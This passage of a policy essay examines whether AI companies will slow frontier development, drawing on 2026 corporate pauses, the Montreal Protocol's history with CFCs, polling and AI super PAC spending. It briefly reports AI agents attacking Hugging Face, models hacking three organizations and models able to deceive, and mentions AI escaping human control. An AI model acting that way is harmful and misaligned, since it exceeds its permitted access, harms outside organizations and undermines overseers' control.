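Other advocates warn the powerful that they will lose their wealth and position to AI. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that anyone who used AI to dominate the world would probably end up dominated by it. But leaders who expect to keep control can ignore this warning, and some who accept it keep building anyway. Alexandr Wang co-wrote the MAIM proposal and now runs Meta's superintelligence lab. Late in 2026 he warned that people could lose control to self-improving AI, and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang never mentioned Meta slowing down.

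*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* proposes talking about suffering instead of extinction. It argues that powerful people are used to hearing that the world might end, and that they may want to acquire a weapon that can kill everyone before their rivals do. They would not want to compete for a future in which AI keeps people, including their own children, alive and in pain. As historical evidence, the essay cites medieval nobles who paid for cathedrals and monasteries because they feared hell. One reader replied that such futures are even more speculative than extinction and that comparisons with hell would make the subject sound like religion. The essay offers no data, and the objection seems strong, though the author suggested that religious language might help with the Trump administration.

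Appeals to legal and reputational loss have somewhat better evidence behind them, because companies changed what they were doing after embarrassing incidents in 2026.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy follows the reasoning in the second row of the table.

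In July OpenAI found that its agents had attacked the AI startup Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. At the end of September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

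Amodei published his first call for a slower pace on 12 September. He said he had not supported the idea in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them to learn about later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

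In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

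Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

So companies will sometimes slow down alone, which players in a strict prisoner's dilemma never would, but they have done it for only weeks at a time. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, by Amodei's account, and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. A company can therefore lose six weeks and keep its place, but not a year. How long a company is willing to wait alone probably depends on how far ahead it is, as Anthropic's February policy states.

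### Concern, liability or advantage

Some of these choices seem to reflect sincere concern. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and so gave up the chance to lead the market. He also claims that Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead in 2026 by withholding its Mythos model from February to June. Both accounts are his own, but a more public example is Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using its products. The dispute shows that the company's leaders will sometimes risk losing business for a principle, though it was not about losing control of AI.

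OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had attacked outsiders, and fear of lawsuits and regulators would explain them at least as well as genuine alarm. Either motive would have led to pauses at that point, so the timing doesn't show which one OpenAI acted on. Fear of liability explains Anthropic's November delay less well, because nothing had just gone wrong.

Sceptics see commercial advantage in that delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, listing it as a risk to investors in the papers for its share sale. The delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from thieves. Securing the weights makes a catastrophe less likely, and it also protects Anthropic's most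 valuable property. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that the company's safety message strengthens its position in the market.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, after falling below their offer price the week before, as Parekh notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). But index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

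Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one is also open to criticism as too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six such waits would add only 12 weeks.

Lobbying may be a better test of motive than delays, because a law that binds every company would remove the excuse of competition. Anthropic has done poorly on this test so far. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, agrees with much of Amodei's second essay but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, which contained none of the essay's sensible proposals. According to Common Dreams, that bill would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has promised to make stronger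 legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests somebody write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic backs it.

Most plausibly, all three motives are at work. Concern seems to make Anthropic's leaders look for precautions, but competition limits how expensive those precautions can be. Even sincere concern is therefore not enough to rely on.

### Staff

A frontier developer can buy more chips, but few people know how to train its models, and competitors want to hire those people. If companies are only months apart, one that goes without an experienced team for even a few weeks could lose its lead. This gives researchers more bargaining power than most employees. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence that they can use it, because OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that stopped the rollout.

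Jacob Coxon used his influence by leaving the AI industry. He resigned on 8 September over the risks of AI, aged 27, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him the next day, as State of AI reported in *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Amodei's first essay appeared three days after that. The resignation may not have influenced the essay, which gives other reasons for slowing down, the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI.

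The drawback of resigning is that the people who stay may be less cautious than those who leave. A joint threat to stop work would be harder to ignore. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made no such threat, so they have not yet tested their power over their employers.

Recruits have some influence before they start work. Amodei claims that rivals adopt responsible practices when candidates ask about them. But Mowshowitz notes that candidates who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care about these practices.

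Staff may also have less power in the future. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, until about the middle of May 2027, although employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings immediately. Until then, staff have a strong financial reason not to hurt the share price. Later, wealth could make them freer to leave, but by then the company may need them less. Anthropic told investors that its models write a "large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Staff who hope to use their scarcity to slow AI down should probably do so soon.

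### Investors and insurers

The people who bought Anthropic's shares when it listed got little say in how the company behaves. As Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains, it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

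This arrangement protects Anthropic's leaders equally from shareholders who want them to take more risks and from those who want them to take fewer. The trustees may not be a firm check either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

The company faces financial pressure even where it faces none from votes. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so it has to grow very quickly or keep raising money. Some of its funding comes from Nvidia, Broadcom and other suppliers,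 which earn more when AI companies buy more chips. Amodei said at the listing that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", but the listing also gave the company many new owners who expect growth.

The filing contains few firm promises to slow down. Mowshowitz understood it to mean that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did too. He also thought the business plan depended on AI that improves AI. The 14-day wait Anthropic adopted a month later goes slightly further than he expected. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, which might make it harder for shareholders to complain later that caution cost them money. Because false statements to investors can bring legal penalties, such a filing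 is somewhat more trustworthy than an essay by the company's head.

Insurers usually encourage safety by charging careless customers more, but this works only for losses they can pay. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, insurers have never had to write policies for such risks. A company also can't lose more than it owns. At Jones's $10 million per life, a disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, about five times what Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading. Insurers could still demand better precautions against smaller harms, such as break-ins by AI agents, and some of these might also prevent larger ones. But insurers have not stopped Anthropic from building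 models whose worst failures may be uninsurable, and investors who had read about those failures still paid more for shares than the company had planned to ask.

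## Why did governments and manufacturers agree to give up CFCs?

Investors and insurers have done little to make restraint profitable for AI companies, but it became profitable for the chemical industry in the 1980s. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, supported the treaty, and every country has since ratified it.

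General Motors developed CFCs in its laboratories in the 1920s. Other refrigerants could poison people or catch fire, but CFCs did neither. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

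In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and researchers had already linked ozone loss to skin cancer in 1971.

DuPont advertised in June 1975 that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted its chairman calling the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale", according to Greenpeace's *Du Pont*. The company asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research, and warned that the industries involved employed 200,000 Americans.

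### Spray cans first

American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Johnson Wax, a large consumer-goods company, gave up CFC sprays in 1975 and others followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned the sprays, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. Sunstein thinks the public responded so strongly because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up a spray can is no hardship.

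Organized protest may have helped a little. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Charlie Harrison guessed that it raised the chance of national bans by 5 to 25 percentage points, though he spent only a few hours on each of his historical cases.

The American ban on CFCs in sprays shows how pressure on one country's companies can help their rivals. European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. The American producers were left with more factories than they needed and couldn't raise prices, so CFCs became a poor business for them.

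Then the pressure faded. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes because they cost more than CFCs and customers wouldn't buy them while CFCs were available.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Nobody had predicted such a fast loss, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it. Aircraft measurements gave strong evidence that they had, but only after governments had signed the treaty. The image of a hole in the sky alarmed the public more than a gradual decline had.

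### What the United States stood to gain

In Reagan's administration, the State Department and the EPA wanted deep cuts in CFCs, while Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies questioned the science and the cost. In May 1987 Thomas Moore, a member of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, sent the White House a memo, *Ozone Background Paper*. He reported that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people alive then or born by 2075. These measures would cost at most $13 billion and bring benefits about 100 times as large. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives and also seemed worthwhile, though by a smaller margin.

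The table gives later estimates from the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), in billions of 1985 dollars, together with the forecasts of ozone loss that Sunstein cites.

| | Nobody cuts | US cuts alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the US | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

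The United States would have gained about $1.35 trillion by cutting CFCs even if no other country did. Sunstein, drawing on the economist Scott Barrett's analysis of these figures, concludes that the country did not face a prisoner's dilemma. A developer in an AI race, by contrast, gets the worst result of all if it alone holds back. The United States still had a strong reason to want a treaty, because acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage. By 2100, growing use in other countries would have destroyed nearly as much ozone as if the United States had done nothing.

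The EPA's estimates could be badly wrong and the benefits would still exceed the costs. The EPA discounted future benefits by 2% a year, but even at 6%, the cancer deaths avoided were worth about 12 times the costs. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, estimated that a complete phase-out would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion just in refrigeration and air conditioning. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of what the EPA expected the United States to gain by acting alone.

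It is harder to know how much these numbers influenced Reagan. The EPA finished its analysis almost a year after the treaty was signed, so only Moore's memo and earlier estimates could have swayed him. On 18 June 1987 he wrote in his diary that he didn't "have the answers". Six days later he approved the State Department's position on every disputed point. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) concludes that the memo must have played a major role, but calls what happened in those six days "something of a mystery". The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, credited Secretary of State George Shultz. The Iran-Contra scandal had also weakened the conservatives in the administration.

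A lawsuit gave officials another reason to want a treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic CFC production by 1986. Without a treaty, the courts would probably have forced the EPA to restrict American companies alone. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* explains that the administration therefore had reason to seek rules that would bind foreign competitors too.

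National costs and benefits only partly explain governments' positions on CFCs. A country's potential gains from giving them up mattered less when the companies that stood to lose had influence over the government. Ozone loss threatened Europeans too, but Britain, France and Italy urged caution. CFC exports mattered to the British economy, and the government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. The British public was also less worried than the American public.

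### Why DuPont changed sides

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began reviewing the evidence and found that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. By September the company publicly supported an international limit. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

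DuPont's managers said they had followed the science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had made its choice in 1986, and that profit was a major reason. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs, and few rivals had the skill or capital to make them. Customers could bear the increase because the coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's price. But there would be no market for substitutes unless governments restricted CFCs.

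Greenpeace describes a DuPont strategy of denial and delay. Sunstein finds the company's reasons for turning against CFCs unclear, but suspects a mixture of public relations and commercial advantage. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, rules out a change of leadership as the explanation, because the senior managers stayed much the same. Smith also dates the expiry of the CFC patents to the 1940s, which counts against some observers' suggestion that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were expiring.

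The chance to profit from substitutes seems to have become a good reason for DuPont to support CFC regulation only once the company faced the threat of strict rules. By 1980 CFCs were already earning little and DuPont had identified possible substitutes, yet that year it helped to found a lobby group to oppose further rules. By 1986 its environmental manager thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. An international treaty offered DuPont a slower phase-out than the EPA wanted, and one that also applied to its European competitors.

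The American rules also favored established companies. The EPA gave all the production permits to existing domestic producers, as the Federal Trade Commission noted in 1988. Scarcity would raise CFC prices, and the EPA estimated that this would transfer between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion from consumers by 2000. It warned that producers who collected this money might delay introducing substitutes. Congress later taxed some of the windfall.

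DuPont gained less from the switch away from CFCs than it had hoped. Electronics companies adopted water-based cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's new chemicals, and Congress restricted some of the substitutes because they also damaged ozone. The company's interests also later diverged from the public's. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours, which split off from DuPont in 2015, lobbied the EPA in 2017 to favor its latest coolants over more environmentally friendly ones.

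### How the treaty made joining worthwhile

The treaty froze CFC use at 1986 levels from 1989, and required a 20% cut in 1993 and a 50% cut in 1998. It would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. A government could therefore ratify early without making the cuts on its own.

DuPont warned that producers could escape the limits by moving to countries outside the treaty. To prevent this, members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members. A country that stayed out could still make CFCs, but it would lose access to most of the world's customers and suppliers. Each new member made staying out more costly for the rest. Sunstein says the trade sanctions also gave members a strong incentive to comply.

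Poorer countries needed a different incentive. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90% of its CFCs. Skin cancer from ozone loss also mainly threatens people with light skin, so many poorer countries had less to gain from the treaty. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person got an extra ten years to comply, according to a White House summary. In 1990 richer members agreed to set up a fund, initially of $400 million, to help developing countries pay for giving up CFCs.

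Expert panels regularly reviewed the science and the available substitutes, and the treaty's members could then tighten the limits. This let doubtful governments accept a moderate cut without committing to a complete ban. The size of the first cut still mattered. American officials who supported the treaty feared that a 20% cut might be worse than nothing, because governments would feel they had done enough. The agreed 50% cut gave producers a better reason to invest in substitutes, and by 1990 even ICI saw a chance to profit from them. That year, members agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

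### What the Kyoto Protocol lacked

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, offered the United States a much worse bargain. Sunstein cites prominent studies that found it would cost the country far more than it gained, perhaps even if every member complied. China and India had no obligation to cut emissions, American companies had no profitable substitute ready to sell, and enforcement was weaker. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, found that the world as a whole should benefit if countries cut emissions cheaply, but he doubted that they would or that the treaty would deliver the promised reductions. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) objected that cost-benefit analysis can't meaningfully settle questions about climate change, and that Sunstein gave too little weight to how many more activities cause it than cause ozone depletion.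 This difference helps to explain Kyoto's trouble, since replacing fossil fuels affects nearly every industry rather than the few affected by replacing a coolant.

### Does AI meet the same conditions?

Refrigerators can keep food cold without CFCs, but superintelligence has no such close substitute. Narrower AI systems, such as those built to design drugs, could provide some of its benefits, but they wouldn't satisfy a company or government that wanted to outdo its rivals at everything.

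The gains from AI are also far larger. CFCs were a billion-dollar-a-year product, whereas Anthropic alone was worth about $2 trillion when it listed. By Jones's estimate, safety might be worth even more to Americans. But nobody can plausibly claim that giving up advanced AI would cost only $21 billion, so the comparison of costs and benefits is much easier to dispute than it was for CFCs.

The evidence of harm is also less settled for AI than it was for CFCs. A commenter on Harrison's post argued that policymakers won't treat AI like CFCs without a clear scientific consensus that it threatens human existence. The ozone case suggests they may need somewhat less. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had explained the Antarctic hole, but those governments had a well-developed chemical theory, measurements of ozone and estimates of the cancers that ozone loss would cause.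 Researchers have no comparable way to measure how close AI is to escaping human control, and expert estimates of the danger differ enormously.

It is also unclear whether a country would gain by restraining itself alone. In the model from Roussel and colleagues, only a state that greatly fears losing control of AI would gain. American chemical companies lost a fifth of the world market after the aerosol ban, but a similar loss in AI might also weaken the country militarily.

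The AI industry is more similar to the CFC industry in its structure. A few companies dominate frontier AI, and they might benefit from strict rules that kept out new competitors. But DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, while an AI developer that pauses can sell only the models it already has. A long halt would be very expensive for Anthropic, which has to pay for all the computing it has ordered. Developers are therefore more likely to support a short delay that binds everyone than a ban on superintelligence.

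Trade restrictions might work on AI chips, because few companies can supply the best ones, but they would be weaker against a country that could make its own. Cheating would also be harder to detect than with CFCs. The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* describes how scientists noticed illegal production of one CFC from its rising level in the atmosphere, and training a model leaves no such trace.

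DuPont came to prefer an international agreement once it expected strict rules at home. American AI developers have less reason to expect such rules while a comprehensive federal law remains doubtful. Even before other countries agree to anything, a bill with enough support to pass, or a lawsuit that forced a regulator to decide by a fixed date, could give developers the same reason to prefer an international agreement.

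## Does the public care enough about AI risk to change votes?

Congress is more likely to pass strict rules for AI if voters demand them. Skin cancer was easy to picture, which helped turn Americans against spray cans in the 1970s, but losing control of AI is harder to picture. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them. But for that worry to become law, people have to act on it, politicians have to expect to gain or lose votes over it, and a bill has to get through the Senate and past the president.

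### What people tell pollsters

Americans of both parties say they want rules for AI. According to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, four in five would keep safety rules even if these slowed development, including almost 80% of Republicans. He also cites a finding that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds of voters in NBC's November 2026 exit poll said AI would harm society more than help it.

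Opinion elsewhere is similar. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to what extent they agreed or disagreed that "AI requires regulation". The average answer leaned towards agreement in all seven countries, and support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. *UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, also found overwhelming support for more active regulation.

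Respondents can agree with a statement like this without giving anything up or ranking AI against issues like hospitals and rents. They may take "regulation" to mean anything from labels on fake videos to a ban on superintelligence. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them.

Far fewer people name AI as an extinction risk unprompted than agree that it is one when a pollster suggests it. In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). A year later Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting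 any. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and 37% for pandemics. The two polls come from different countries, and both are older than the AI incidents of 2026, so the 9% may well be higher now. But much of the difference is probably because most people who agree that AI could end humanity weren't thinking about it before the pollster mentioned it.

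In a June 2025 survey, people also ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries.

Low salience matters because public opinion on an issue threatens a legislator only if it changes votes. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 66,000 want stricter AI rules and 15,000 oppose them. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would switch their votes over the issue, a legislator who votes against the rules loses 660 votes and one who votes for them loses 1,500. Political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found something similar across American policy. They compared what different groups wanted on nearly 1,800 policy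 questions with what the government later did, and found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect, while those of wealthy people and organized interests had a much larger one.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a more demanding test, which made respondents choose between pairs of imaginary regulations. The regulations differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (roughly 56% versus 44%). The other two features mattered about a quarter as much.

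People therefore prefer safety when they have to trade it off against innovation, but by less than the 80% figures suggest. The proposals also dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and warfare rather than superintelligence. American respondents showed no clear preference between international and national rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, so neither public seems to be asking for an agreement that would hold both countries back. Respondents with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Most people who decide AI policy probably belong to that group.

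### From worry to action

The research group Social Change Lab has described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who act on it. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it planned to show people different AI harms and measure whether they would then take actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

The resulting British trial, in March 2026, had 3,467 participants. Social Change Lab preregistered it, committing to a method before seeing any results. The researchers randomly assigned people to read about different harms and combined measures of their willingness to act into an index. Environmental harms scored highest, at 100, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

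Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk did worst overall, though it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

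| Harm | Social Change Lab's index (Britain) | Place among six themes in Trippenbach and colleagues (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 | Not tested |
| Jobs | 58 | First |
| Relationships | 38 | Not tested (children came second) |
| Extinction | 14 | Last |

The two studies used different methods in different countries, so their agreement about extinction carries some weight. But both mainly rank the harms against one another. A score of 14 doesn't mean 14% of people would act, and a message that comes last in a forced choice may still persuade people who hear it alone. The American respondents only had to pick messages, not act on them. The American study's four authors all work for organizations that campaign or advise on AI policy or political messaging, and they argue for the strategy their test supports.

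The studies disagree about jobs, which came first in the American test but well behind environmental harms in the British one. Focus groups described by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest a reason. People worried a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw this as a political matter, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

In the American test, even messages about catastrophe got a moderate response when they were about weapons of mass destruction. These messages appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A warning that terrorists might use AI to make a biological weapon is also a warning about catastrophic AI risk, and it involves a villain and a method people already understand.

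Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages about extinction did poorly. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives. All three come from older psychology, and the message test doesn't show which is right. The 1983 film *The Day After*, about a nuclear war, seems to count against the first, because it was full of death but still affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, while nobody has comparable memories of an AI takeover.

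Even a message that changes people's minds may not change what they do. In two preregistered experiments, researchers used chatbots to try to persuade 14,779 people on various subjects. The chatbots raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behavior were correlated. Campaigners who choose the message that does best in an opinion poll may therefore choose one that does less to change behavior. Signing a petition at the end of a survey also takes only a moment, while changing one's vote may mean giving up a party one prefers on every other issue.

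### Should campaigners talk about extinction?

People who hear the argument for extinction risk at length often become more worried. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose between broad ranges, and it moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

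Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from a wish to agree with the speaker, who also helped to write the study. The audience was also unusual, since 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the talk, 96% agreed, a gain of two people. More interestingly, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

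A randomized experiment gives better evidence that warnings can change minds. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave American participants different articles about AI and asked for their views before and after. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. But the views of the 97 people who read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks shifted substantially. The researchers asked them right after they finished reading, so the change may not have lasted.

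The public can understand the argument, though it seems to move fewer people to act than other arguments do. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons for campaigners to state the danger plainly rather than talk about something else. People notice when someone is hiding what they think. Officials react better to frank talk about superintelligence than campaigners expect. Measures against deepfakes or job losses wouldn't prevent anyone from building superintelligence. And there may not be time to lead the public to the main problem through smaller ones.

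The first reason applies only to people who hide their views. Someone who fears both unemployment and extinction can honestly begin with unemployment. As evidence for the second reason, Soares recalls a dinner at which people worried about AI brought up terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity. This is one man's experience with officials, not voters. Both sides may be right about the audiences they know.

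The third reason is the hardest to answer. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about everyday harms will create demand for measures that also reduce catastrophic harms. This could work for rules that address both, such as independent testing and incident reports. But a law that keeps children away from chatbots would leave a company free to train a superintelligence, and legislators who passed it might feel they had dealt with AI.

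Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about catastrophe and warning about immediate harms. In experiments with 10,800 American and British participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Some politicians already combine the two. On election night in November, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia told supporters that tech titans were building bunkers even as they warned that their own technology might cause human extinction. He connected a remote danger with many of his voters' existing resentment of the very rich.

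### Money in the midterms

The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which both sides of the AI debate spent heavily, mostly through super PACs. These political committees may spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with a candidate. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's report.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Stricter regulation | Light federal rules |
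| Backers include | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman |
| Spent | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time. A separate tracker, which covers only House and Senate seats, put the AI groups' spending at $79 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The groups' own totals are higher, probably in part because they also spent on state races.

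Leading the Future's win rate looks much better, but a group can have a high win rate without influencing any race. If it backs ten candidates who each already have a 95% chance of winning, it can expect nine or ten winners even if its spending has no effect. A group that backs ten candidates in even races and raises each one's chance from 50% to 60% can expect only six winners, but that is one more than it could expect without its help.

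Leading the Future behaved much like the first group, spending about $10 million after the primaries, mostly on safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analyzed official records shortly before the election and found that the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Donors who want access to members of Congress also have reason to fund candidates in safe seats, who are almost certain to win.

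Even candidates who win may not vote as their backers hope. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, has called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids".

Most of the money went into the primaries, and much of that into one contest. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI, ran for a Democratic nomination in Manhattan. He lost to Micah Lasher in June, even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation.

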